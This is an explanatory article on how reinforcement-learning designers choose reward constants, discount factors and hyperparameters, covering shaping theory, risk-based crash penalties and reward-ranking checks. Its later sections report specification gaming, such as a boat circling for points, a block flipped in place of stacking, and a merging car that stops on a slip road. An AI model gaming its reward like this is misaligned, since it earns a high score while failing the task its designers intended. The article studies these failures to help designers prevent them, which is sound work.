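# Choosing reward constants and hyperparameters in reinforcement learning: tuning, specification gaming and reproducibility

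## Rewards, hyperparameters and how they are usually chosen

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving a number, called the reward, after each one. Researchers have trained programs this way to play Go and Dota, race simulated cars and control robots. Before training starts, people have to choose many numbers. Some define the reward, such as how much to add for a success or subtract for a collision. Others, called hyperparameters, are settings of the learning algorithm. Both kinds strongly affect the result, and people usually choose them by training the program, looking at the outcome and adjusting the numbers.

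### The learning loop

The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and a reward function gives the step a numerical score. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which maps each state to the probabilities of the possible actions. An episode is a series of steps with a natural end, such as one game or one drive.

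What the algorithm tries to maximise is reward added up over time, the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value when γ is 0.99, and less than 0.003% when γ is 0.9.

A training run begins with a policy that acts more or less at random. The algorithm collects experience, adjusts the policy to make actions with higher returns more likely, and repeats this with the new policy for a fixed number of steps, often millions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network and the adjustments change its weights. At the end, the designer has a trained policy and a learning curve, which plots return against training steps.

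### A reward function is usually a weighted sum

Suppose a small wheeled robot has to reach a charging dock 8 metres away without touching the furniture. A designer might write the reward for each step as:

reward = 1 × (metres gained towards the dock) + 10 × (docked) − 5 × (collision) − 0.01

Each metre lost counts as negative, and the last term is a small time penalty. The reward constants are 1, 10, 5 and 0.01.

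To measure success, the designer also needs a task metric, such as the share of trials in which the robot docks within 2,000 steps and touches nothing. Designers seldom use the metric itself as the reward, which would mean giving 1 for a clean docking and 0 otherwise. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) explain that such a reward is sparse, so an agent that almost never succeeds has almost nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add shaping reward, such as the robot's reward per metre, which guides learning but does not measure the outcome.

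Reward shaping can make training much faster. Mathewson (2024) reports in *The Reward Problem* that OpenAI trained its Dota-playing agent on a weighted sum of many game signals. When the company tried rewarding only wins and losses, training was an order of magnitude slower and stalled for a while partway through.

The drawback is that the best policy now depends on the relative sizes of the constants. Suppose the robot has two routes. One goes round the furniture, takes 400 steps and touches nothing. The other goes through a gap, takes 200 steps and bumps a chair halfway. Without discounting, the clean route earns 8 + 10 − 4 = 14 and the bumping route earns 8 + 10 − 2 − 5 = 11, which is the order the designer wants. If the designer then raises the time penalty from 0.01 to 0.05 per step, perhaps because the robot seemed slow, the clean route earns −2 and the bumping route earns 3. The policy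 that maximises reward now bumps the chair and so fails the task metric every time.

### The settings of the algorithm

The list of hyperparameters varies from one algorithm to another. These are the ones a newcomer will meet most often:

| Hyperparameter | What it does |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | Sets how far each update moves the network's weights; too high and training can collapse, too low and it crawls |
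| Discount factor (γ) | Sets how much later rewards count |
| Exploration setting | Sets how often the agent tries something other than its current best action |
| Batch size | Sets how many recorded steps go into each update |
| Passes over the data | Sets how often the algorithm reuses experience before collecting more |
| Replay memory size | Sets how many old steps the algorithm keeps, in methods that learn from stored experience |
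| Clipping range | Limits how much one update can change the policy in PPO, a widely used algorithm |
| Network size | Sets how complicated a policy the network can represent |

Ranking these settings by importance would be risky. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) reports that even settings people often overlook can determine whether an algorithm succeeds or fails, yet many papers tune only two or three. An algorithm's hyperparameter sensitivity is how much its performance depends on tuning its settings again for each environment.

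The best hyperparameters also depend on the reward. DQN, the DeepMind agent that learned to play dozens of Atari games in 2015, received +1 whenever the game score rose and −1 whenever it fell, whatever the size of the change. This put games with very different scoring on one scale, so a single learning rate worked for all of them. DeepMind's team found that rate and the other settings through informal searches on a few of the games. Multiplying every reward constant by 100 doesn't change the best policy, but it may well require a new learning rate. It therefore makes sense to treat the reward constants and hyperparameters as one configuration. A reward function has to work within a learning context made up of the algorithm, its hyperparameters and the environment.

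### Why the discount factor belongs to both sides

Formally, the discount factor γ is part of the task's definition. A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a task, includes it along with the states, actions, transition probabilities and reward function. γ sets how strongly earlier rewards are preferred to later ones, so changing it can change which policy is best.

In the robot example, changing γ can change which route has the higher return, even with the original reward constants. Assume the robot gains its 8 metres at an even rate on either route. With γ at 0.999, the clean route has a discounted return of about 10.0 and the bumping route about 9.1. With γ at 0.99, the returns are 1.2 and 2.1, because the docking bonus at the end of the long clean route has shrunk to almost nothing.

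Setting γ close to 1 makes learning harder. *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021) cites two suspected causes: the values the algorithm has to estimate become more complex, and the gap in value between a good action and a bad one can collapse. The paper also warns that a policy that is optimal for a small γ can be very poor for a long-run goal, though a small γ may help when data are scarce, by keeping the learner from fitting noise. In an experiment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), an agent learned to adjust the settings of an optimisation algorithm as it ran. Higher discount factors gave better policies with two of the three reward functions, mainly on the larger problems, but also made learning less stable.

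So in practice people choose γ to suit the algorithm. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) notes that researchers had recently begun to treat it as a hyperparameter, and Booth and colleagues consider it as much a parameter of the environment as a setting of the learner. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis, says that γ should ideally come from the task, but acknowledges that deep reinforcement learning is generally much more stable with γ below 1, even when the objective is undiscounted.

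One solution is to use two discount factors. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines the goal with a separate "evaluation discount factor". The designer chooses this factor based on the task, trains with whatever γ works, and judges the resulting policy by the evaluation factor. The robot's task metric already serves this purpose, since it counts clean dockings without discounting.

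### Guess, train, look, adjust

The designer usually arrives at 10 for docking and 5 for a collision by guessing and then adjusting. She starts with values that look reasonable or come from an earlier project, trains an agent, reads the learning curve and watches the robot drive. The robot might stop a metre short of the dock and stay there. She suspects that the collision penalty is too heavy for a place where small contacts are common, so she halves it and trains again. Now the robot docks but clips a table leg on the way, so she raises the penalty a little, lowers the learning rate because the curve looked jagged, and trains again. She stops when she is satisfied with the behaviour or runs out of time.

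As Mathewson retells it, Sony AI at first rewarded its Gran Turismo racing agent for progress round the track. The agent learned to follow a fast opponent and collect the progress reward without risking a crash, so the team added a reward for passing.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares systems that use language models to design rewards, describes the same cycle of proposing a reward, training, evaluating and revising. A footnote gives the cycle's joking name, "graduate student descent", after gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. Most of the rewards in these systems are still weighted sums, and the later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients.

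Two studies suggest that people commonly design rewards by trial and error. Booth and colleagues found that 22 of 24 expert practitioners (92%) had designed their most recent reward function this way. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) asked researchers who had published work on driving how they had chosen their rewards. They received descriptions of the process for eight papers. In all eight cases, the researchers had set up a linear reward function and then revised its weights or terms by hand until they were satisfied with the agent's driving.

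Both samples are small. The first figure is self-reported, and the second covers a single application and only those authors who replied, out of 19 papers under review. Booth and colleagues later cite the second figure as all of the surveyed publications, which is too strong. Still, the two figures agree, and researchers have little obvious reason to say they use trial and error if they don't. The figures also provide little evidence about researchers who never write a reward. Most studies use benchmarks that come with one, as Roy (2024) observes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and the problem becomes pressing when someone builds for a real application.

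There is no equally direct count for hyperparameters in reinforcement learning. *Deep Configuration Performance Learning* (2024) offers a rough comparison from a neighbouring field. It surveyed studies that use deep learning to predict how software settings affect performance, and found that 63 of 99 had tuned their hyperparameters manually.

### When the score goes up and the task does not get done

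Trial and error depends on the designer noticing problems, which can be easy to miss when the learning curve is rising. Specification gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking, is behaviour that scores highly on the reward function as written but does not achieve what the designer intended.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course but none directly for getting round it. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race and included the game in an internal benchmark. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players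 without having to finish the race.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, locate the fault in the specification, not the learning algorithm. They treat the reward for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed which policy was best. They add that the circling boat is a success if the aim is to test how well an algorithm maximises a given score, and a failure only if the aim is to have it race.

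Repeatable shaping reward is one cause of this result, and it could affect the docking robot too. If the designer rewarded metres gained but forgot to penalise metres lost, a robot covering 0.04 metres per step could shuttle back and forth for 2,000 steps and earn 20 without ever docking, whereas a prompt, clean arrival would earn 14. A missing condition can have the same effect. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and received reward for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

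Newer benchmarks also have the problem. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, nine of 67 policies trained on the walking and crawling tasks of a humanoid-robot benchmark exceeded 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but human raters judged all nine unnatural.

### What a good score leaves open

Suppose the designer reports that her robot earned an average return of 13.5. Three questions remain, and evidence about one does little to answer the others.

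In Booth and colleagues' sense, a reward encodes the task if the best policy under the reward is also the best under the task metric. The return cannot be used to check this, because it is calculated from the reward formula that is in doubt. Checking requires the task metric, observation of the agent's behaviour, or the kind of arithmetic that exposed the bumping route.

A score may not recur on new runs. Each run depends on a seed, the number that starts the random generator and so affects the network's first weights and the actions the agent tries. Runs that differ only in their seed can end with very different scores. Tuning makes this worse. If the designer tried 30 configurations with one run each and kept the best, its score was probably due partly to luck, and fresh runs of the same configuration will tend to score lower. The remedy is to freeze the configuration and run it again on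 several new seeds. This tests only whether the score recurs, so a boat that circles the lagoon on every seed would pass.

The final constants are enough to rerun the robot if the paper reports all of them. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step. To repeat the search for those constants, a reader also needs to know which values the designer tried, in what order, why she changed them, and how many configurations and runs she used, which is the tuning budget. According to *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, most papers give only the final hyperparameters or the results of a grid search. Trials that shaped the configuration but were not reported are unrecorded tuning. Without a record of them, a reader cannot tell whether one algorithm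 beat another because it is better or because it was tuned with 200 runs and the other with five.

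## Deriving reward constants from the task

Suppose a designer gives her robot a reward of 10 for docking and a penalty of 5 for a collision. The reward function ranks every possible behaviour by its return, whether or not she intended a ranking. She prefers a clean docking to staying put, and staying put to knocking over a lamp. The constants are right when the reward function's ranking matches hers, and she can work out much of that on paper before training the robot.

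### Rescaling rewards and adding constants

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number. This doesn't change the ranking of policies, although it can disrupt learning. The ranking depends only on the ratios between the constants, so the designer can fix one constant arbitrarily and express the others relative to it.

The ratio of the collision penalty to the time penalty is the number of steps of delay that are as bad as one collision. With a collision penalty of 5 and a time penalty of 0.01 per step, that number is 500, so the clean route is worth its extra 200 steps. If the time penalty is 0.05, the number falls to 100 and the detour is no longer worth taking. The designer could have avoided that mistake by first deciding how many extra steps she would accept to avoid hitting a chair. If she would accept 1,000, the collision penalty should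 be 1,000 times the time penalty.

Raising the time penalty from 0.01 to 0.05 is the same as adding −0.04 to the reward at every step. Unlike rescaling, adding a constant can change which behavior earns the most, because the return gains the constant once per step and so changes more in long episodes than in short ones. With an added constant c, the clean route earns 14 + 400c and the bumping route earns 11 + 200c, so the bumping route earns more once c falls below −0.015. A positive constant can reward delay. For example, adding 0.02 would turn the 0.01 time penalty into a 0.01 bonus per step. A robot that docked promptly and cleanly would then earn 22, while one that loitered and docked on the 2,000th step would earn 38.

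In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox says that adding a constant to every reward is safe if all possible trajectories from each state have the same length. (A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one episode.) Tasks that never end and tasks with a fixed number of steps meet this condition, but tasks that stop at a goal or a failure usually don't. In one of Knox's examples, an agent should reach a goal cell in a grid as quickly as possible and receives −1 per step until it gets there. The return is then minus the time to the goal, which is what the designer wants to maximise. Adding 1 to every reward gives all policies a return of 0, and adding 2 makes the best policy one that never reaches the goal.

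### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

The robot's reward per metre is a hint about how to reach the dock, and hints can change which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping reward that cannot. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, which gives each state a number for how promising it looks. For a move from state s to state s′, the shaping reward is:

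F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why this is safe, add up the discounted shaping rewards over an episode of T steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes, leaving only the first and last potentials. Every policy starts from the same state, so the first potential is the same for all of them.

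In a task that never ends, the end term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. For tasks with episodes, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard rule of setting Φ to zero in every terminal state, with a matching condition where a time limit ends the episode. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but no step follows the final state to subtract its potential. Under this rule, shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to the return of every policy, so it can't change which one is best.

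For the robot, a natural potential is minus the distance to the dock in metres. Without discounting, F is then exactly the number of metres gained, so the designer's reward of 1 per metre, with losses counted as negative, already has the right form for any trial that ends at the dock. With γ at 0.99 it no longer does. The correct shaping reward would be the old distance minus 0.99 times the new one. The difference looks trivial, but it decides which route wins. These are the discounted returns at γ = 0.99:

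| Behaviour | No shaping | Plain reward per metre | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean route | −0.8 | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| Staying put | −1.0 | −1.0 | 7.0 |
| Bumping route | −1.4 | 2.1 | 6.6 |

The plain reward per metre favours the bumping route because the robot collects the reward for its 8 metres sooner that way. Potential-based shaping adds 8 to all three returns, so it keeps the order the designer wants.

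*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* explains that single steps in a loop can earn positive shaping reward, but no policy can raise its total by looping. This corrects the claim people sometimes make that a loop earns no shaping reward at all. For example, if the robot stands still 8 metres from the dock, it earns a shaping reward of 8 − 0.99 × 8 = 0.08 per step. If it stood there for ever, its discounted total would be 8, the same as for driving straight to the dock.

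*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which obtains potentials from models that interpret images, points out that the best policies stay the same even when the potential Φ is wrong or changes during training. A bad potential may still slow learning.

Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer knows nothing about the environment's transitions or its original reward, potential-based shaping is the only added reward, apart from rescaling, that is sure to preserve the optimal policies. They traced some well-known shaping bugs to rewards that lacked this form. The same fault makes a robot shuttle back and forth when it is rewarded for metres gained but not penalised for metres lost. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised the full set of reward transformations that preserve optimal policies.

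A common alternative is to reward the agent with the value of Φ at each step. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* calls this direct reward shaping and contrasts it with potential-based shaping, which rewards improvements in Φ. Under direct shaping, a car might receive a reward at every step for being near the centre of its lane, so its total reward depends on how long it stays there. A designer also cannot simply convert an arbitrary reward into a potential. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that researchers proposed such a conversion in 2015, but others showed in 2022 that it could change the best policy.

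The guarantee concerns only the best policy, and a training run may stop well short of that. Knox adds that people often overlook the theorem's assumptions, including a "tabular" learner, which stores a separate value for each state instead of using a neural network. Shaped returns also become misleading when episodes start in different places. A robot that starts 2 metres from the dock collects 6 less in shaping than one that starts 8 metres away, even if both drive equally well.

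Shaping that leaves the optimal policy unchanged also preserves any mistakes in the underlying reward. If the collision penalty is too small, the optimal policy will collide too often with or without shaping.

### From an acceptable risk to a penalty

The detour calculation gave a collision penalty for a case in which the designer knows what each route will lead to. Usually she has to weigh a likely success against an unlikely disaster. Knox and colleagues use a standard idea from utility theory. Take three outcomes for a self-driving car: it crashes, it stays parked, or it completes the trip. If people rank them in that order, there must be some probability of success at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked. This is the indifference point p:

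G(idle) = pG(success) + (1 − p)G(crash)

G is the return of each outcome. Knox and colleagues use the equation to find the risk implied by an existing reward, but a designer can also choose the risk and solve for the penalty.

Suppose staying parked earns 0 and a completed trip earns 10, all of it for progress. A car that crashes halfway has collected 5 by then and loses a penalty C, so the crash earns 5 − C. The designer decides that one crash per 100,000 trips is the most she would tolerate before preferring to leave the car parked. Then p is 0.99999, and:

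0 = 0.99999 × 10 + 0.00001 × (5 − C)

C = 999,995

The penalty comes to about one million, against 10 for a successful trip. Almost all of it comes from dividing the value of a trip by the tolerated risk, and the 5 for partial progress hardly matters. If the designer tolerated one crash per 1,000 trips, C would be 9,995. The equation can also be solved for the crash rate that a given penalty tolerates. With a penalty of 50, five times the reward for a successful trip, driving is still worthwhile for any car that completes more than 4.5 trips per crash.

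The tolerated risk is an upper limit. At one crash per 100,000 trips, the car's expected return is 0, the same as if it had stayed parked, and halving the crash rate raises it to 5. The equation also leaves out discounting. Knox and colleagues consider this omission correct for judging episodic tasks, whatever γ the algorithm uses for learning. By Knox's calculation, at ten steps a second and a γ of 0.99, a reward loses 90% of its value in about 23 seconds. The penalty for a crash five minutes into the drive would then count for practically nothing at the start.

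The designer still has to decide how much risk to tolerate. One option is to base this on the risk people already accept from human drivers. Another is to express every term in money, so that the terms need no further weights. Knox and colleagues suggest this for driving and note that governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life. At that figure, if a trip is worth a total of $10 to everyone involved, one death per 1.16 million trips would cancel out the benefit.

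Other outcomes are harder to value, such as the fine, court time or prison sentence a driver may face for breaking the law. Progress is also hard to value, because a reward proportional to distance gives the same expected score to a taxi that always stops halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues say they would prefer the one that completes half its trips. This suggests treating progress as shaping and assigning the real value to arrival. In the car example, doing so changes the penalty only from 999,995 to 999,990.

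### Why designers shrink the penalty

A crash penalty of one million represents the preference correctly but makes training very hard. The agent drives badly at first. If it crashes on every second trip, driving has an expected return of about −500,000, while staying parked has a return of 0. Staying parked is the better choice at that skill level, so the agent learns not to move and never gets the practice it needs to learn to drive.

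Later, crashes are so rare that the expected return is hard to estimate. A completed trip earns 10 and a crash earns −999,990, so near the tolerated risk the return has a standard deviation of about 3,200. The designer may want to tell a car that crashes once in 100,000 trips from one that crashes half as often, but their expected returns differ by only 5. Even if she averaged the returns from 10 million trips, her estimate of a car's expected return would have a standard error of about 1. The same noise affects the learning algorithm's estimates of whether a small change in driving is an improvement.

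Rescaling doesn't help, because dividing every reward by 100,000 turns the penalty into 10 and the value of a trip into 0.0001. Knox also warns about algorithms that clip rewards to a fixed range, using the example of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the destination. Clipping these rewards to between −1 and 1 would make the penalty for a collision the same size as the reward for arriving.

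Designers understandably choose a penalty of 10 or 100 instead, because the agent keeps moving, the learning curve rises, and the car may drive quite well in the simulator. But the penalty no longer corresponds to a level of risk that anyone would accept.

### What published driving rewards imply

Knox and colleagues looked for this problem in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. The sample included every such paper they could find at the top robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from respected venues closer to driving. They examined ten in detail, usually with help from the papers' authors. From this work they developed eight sanity checks:

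| Check | Sign of trouble | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages a way of driving instead of measuring outcomes | Keep shaping separate and report the return without it, use a safe method, or remove it |
| Mismatched preferences | People agree that one trajectory is better, but the other has the higher return | Change the reward to match |
| Undesired risk tolerance | The indifference point allows more risk than people accept | Change the constants to match the accepted risk |
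| Learnable loopholes | Trained agents misbehave in a way that earns reward | Stop rewarding that behaviour |
| Missing attributes | An outcome matters but does not affect the reward | Add it |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | Remove the overlap |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer revises the reward to improve an agent's performance | Revise it only to measure outcomes better, or tune a separate shaping reward |
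| Incomplete description | A paper omits the full reward, the discount factor, the termination conditions or the time step | Write down all of them and the reasons |

Failing any of the first four checks shows a fault in the reward. Failing one of the last four is a warning.

Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 reward functions included shaping and thought two more arguably did. One penalised changing lanes, for example, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably. Eight of the 13 came from the ten papers they examined in detail, and none of those eight papers separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it preserved the best policy.

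To check which preferences the reward functions imply, Knox and colleagues compared the returns of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. They could make this comparison for nine of the ten papers they examined closely; in the tenth, a collision appeared to be impossible. In seven of the nine, the car that crashed got the higher return.

The 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator, used a reward that gave a higher return for crashing than for staying parked. The reward added 1 for each metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 per unit of collision damage. For an assumed 1 km trip, Knox and colleagues calculated a return of 1,003 for arriving, 501 for crashing halfway and 0 for staying parked. In a later paper, the crash returned 175 and the parked car −3,711, because the parked car accumulated penalties for not travelling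 at the desired speed.

The other two rewards ranked crashing below staying parked, so Knox and colleagues could calculate their indifference points. One, from a paper on crossing intersections, gave −10 for a collision, +1 for getting across and −0.01 per step. In total, crashing earned −10.1, waiting until time ran out earned −1 and crossing earned 0.8. The indifference point was 0.83, or about five successful crossings per crash. Each crossing was about 20 metres long, so this meant one collision every 0.11 km.

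The other reward, from a system called LeTS-Drive, came out at one collision every 1.02 km. (The appendix prints a return of −515.71 for the crash here, but the reward formula gives about −2,342, which is the value that leads to 1.02 km.)

Knox and colleagues compared these figures with human crash rates. They estimated the rate for legally drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 by multiplying the sober rate for that age group by 37. Even under the most cautious of the nine rewards, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as these drivers scored higher by driving than by staying parked.

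One of the seven rewards that favoured the crash was for a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say real-world safety standards should not apply to it. They call the human figures very rough bounds on the risk that American society accepts. They also had to assume route lengths, speeds and other details where papers gave none. They expect other reasonable assumptions to produce the same overall result, and the 2,000-fold gap leaves a lot of room for error.

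They calculated returns without discounting, although nearly all the papers used discounting in training. Discounting would not have helped in the CARLA case, because the penalty comes after the progress and would shrink more than the reward for that progress. A crash in a simulator hurts nobody, so a lenient reward may be a sensible aid to training. The finding is more serious for anyone who uses the return to measure good driving.

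### Can the agent learn from the true penalty?

The obvious objection is that the lenient penalties were there for a reason: with a realistic one, the car may never start moving.

Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or using explicit and rigorous shaping. They also argue that no single lenient penalty solves the problem, because the penalty that discourages crashes without stopping the car depends on how well the car currently drives and would have to grow as the driving improved. The true reward is part of the task and should not depend on the agent's skill. They therefore propose fixing the true penalty first, then starting training with a much smaller one and gradually raising it to the true value. The smaller penalty counts as temporary shaping, and once the penalty reaches its true value, the best policy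 is the one the designer specified.

Related research supports the principle. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* describes a 2022 algorithm, Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, that reduces its shaping rewards during training so that the policies that were best under the original reward are best again by the end. But Knox and colleagues did not train a car this way, and they list a demonstration as future work. Their reply is convincing about how to specify the task but less so about learning, because once the penalty reaches one million, the agent again has to learn from an event that happens once in 100,000 trips. Increasing the penalty gradually may prevent the car from getting stuck at the start, but it doesn't give the agent more crashes to learn from.

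### Comparing rankings before training

Knox says reward design has no best practices yet and sketches what they might be. The designer chooses the simplest set of outcomes that separates success from failure, combines them in a weighted sum, adjusts the weights until the reward ranks outcomes and gambles as she does, and then evaluates the result. To follow this procedure, she needs a way to measure how closely the reward's ranking agrees with her own.

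Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of trajectories, or gambles between trajectories, and says which is better. The designer then calculates the returns of the same trajectories under a candidate reward and discount factor, and compares the two sets of preferences:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

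P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the person. The formula is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between rankings. It equals 1 for complete agreement and −1 for a complete reversal.

The paper works through a driving example in which success earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A fourth option, a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash, has an expected return of 4. The gamble therefore ranks above staying parked under this reward, but most people would rather stay parked. The reward's ranking matches people's preferences on the other five of the six possible pairs, so σ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

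The coefficient gives every pair equal weight, so the score is 0.67 even though the one pair in the wrong order is the one that matters for safety. It also tests only the pairs on the list. If the designer lowered the crash return to −91, all six pairs would agree and the score would be 1, but the reward would still rank driving with one crash in 11 trips above staying parked. A designer who cares about one crash in 100,000 trips has to include a gamble with those odds in the list.

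Unlike the raw return, the coefficient does not change when the designer rescales the reward. Muslimani and colleagues also prove that, in tasks that never end, potential-based shaping leaves it unchanged as long as the trajectories in each pair share the same distribution of starting states. The designer can compute it without knowing the correct reward or training an agent for each candidate. She does need varied trajectories, which in these experiments came from agents partly trained on different rewards. For the small task in the 2025 study, scores from 12 trajectories correlated strongly with scores from 1,200.

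That task was Hungry-Thirsty, a four-by-four grid with food and water in the corners. The agent should spend as little time hungry as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Eleven practitioners tried to pick the better of two ready-made reward functions, guided by a domain expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. Each participant worked under three conditions: with the reward functions alone, with the coefficient added, and with both the coefficient and a plot of the two rankings. To find out which reward was better, the researchers trained three kinds of agent on each one, using several hyperparameter settings and ten seeds.

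Participants chose the better reward 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it and 95% with the plot as well. Their average workload ratings fell from 3.19 on a seven-point scale to 1.96 with the coefficient and 1.83 with both. They were also quicker on average, but the differences were not statistically significant, and the times did not include producing the expert's ranking.

The gains in accuracy are large, but the test was favourable. The researchers took the "expert" ranking from the task metric, which they also used to decide which reward was better, so the coefficient carried direct information about the right answer. In practice, an expert's preferences would be less consistent, and the designer would have to come up with the weights.

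Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) addressed both points in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They asked 11 practitioners to set all eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of clips and chosen the better landing in each, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. All participants saw the two returns for each pair, so they could have counted the agreements themselves. Six of them also received the coefficient after every change of weights. The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward, with five seeds, and measured how often the craft touched down on the pad.

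The average success rate was 63% in the group with the coefficient and 20% in the control group without it. The first group also reported a 30% lower workload. With so few people, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The control group's average of 0.20 and standard error of 0.20 are what five participants would produce if one reward worked almost perfectly and the other four failed. The p-value of 0.042 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. The two studies found effects in the same direction, but together they involved only 22 participants. They also used individual trajectories, not gambles, so they don't show whether the coefficient helps people set a penalty for a rare disaster.

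The coefficient did little to reduce the number of attempts. Participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it. The 2026 paper therefore introduces Soft-TAC, which lets a computer fit the reward to the preferences directly. Soft-TAC replaces the count of agreements with a smooth function of the difference between the two returns, which the usual methods for training neural networks can optimise. On Lunar Lander and two simulated robot tasks, rewards learned this way matched or outperformed those learned with the standard method. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, they captured different driving styles more distinctly.

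## Checking a reward for specification gaming

A designer can find some loopholes by calculating the returns of different behaviours by hand, because a single constant can decide whether the best policy does the task. These calculations cover only the behaviours she has thought of, and a trained agent may find others, so she has to keep checking for specification gaming once training starts.

### Loop or finish

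Imagine a boat race that lasts at most 1,000 steps. Like OpenAI's boat in its lagoon, the boat can circle and hit a target worth 10 every 5 steps. Or it can sail straight to the finish, hitting no targets on the way, and arrive at step 50 for a bonus B that ends the episode. Without discounting, circling earns 200 × 10 = 2,000, so finishing is better only if B is more than 2,000. With discounting, finishing is better if:

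B > 10(γ⁵ + γ¹⁰ + … + γ¹⁰⁰⁰) / γ⁵⁰

| Discount factor | Bonus needed (approx.) | Better option if B = 500 | Better option if B = 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | Circling | Finishing |
| 0.99 | 321 | Finishing | Finishing |
| 0.9 | 2,800 | Circling | Circling |

As γ decreases, the threshold falls and then rises because discounting reduces the value of both the later targets and the bonus. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.99 removes most of the value of the later targets but leaves the bonus with about 61% of its value. At 0.9, the bonus has only 0.5% of its value left, while the first target still has 59%. The threshold is lowest, at about 258, when γ is near 0.98.

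So a reward that is sound under one discount factor can be gamed under another. A designer who adds up the rewards without discounting and sets B to 2,500 makes finishing better than circling. But if she then trains at γ = 0.9 because learning is more stable, the best policy is to circle.

### When a more capable agent does worse

A weak agent may never find the behaviour that maximises a faulty reward, so the reward can look fine until the agent improves. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the main early experiment on this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting restrictions during a pandemic, managing a diabetic patient's blood glucose, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on nine flawed versions of the tasks' true rewards and used the true rewards for evaluation. Some flawed versions gave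 a term the wrong weight, while others measured the wrong quantity or measured the right one over too small an area.

They then varied the agents' capability by changing the size of the network, how finely the agent could control its actions, how noisy its observations were, and how long it trained. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one.

A clear case is a motorway junction where the agent controls a car joining from a slip road. The true objective was a short average journey time, but the reward was average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge, but those with larger networks learned to stop on the slip road, which kept the more numerous cars on the motorway from slowing down. Average speed rose, but so did average journey time, because the stopped car never reached its destination.

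The agent's behaviour changed abruptly. Pan and colleagues call such changes phase transitions, where an agent past some threshold of capability acts in a qualitatively different way and the true reward drops sharply. A designer who plotted the true reward for the smaller networks would have had no warning of this drop.

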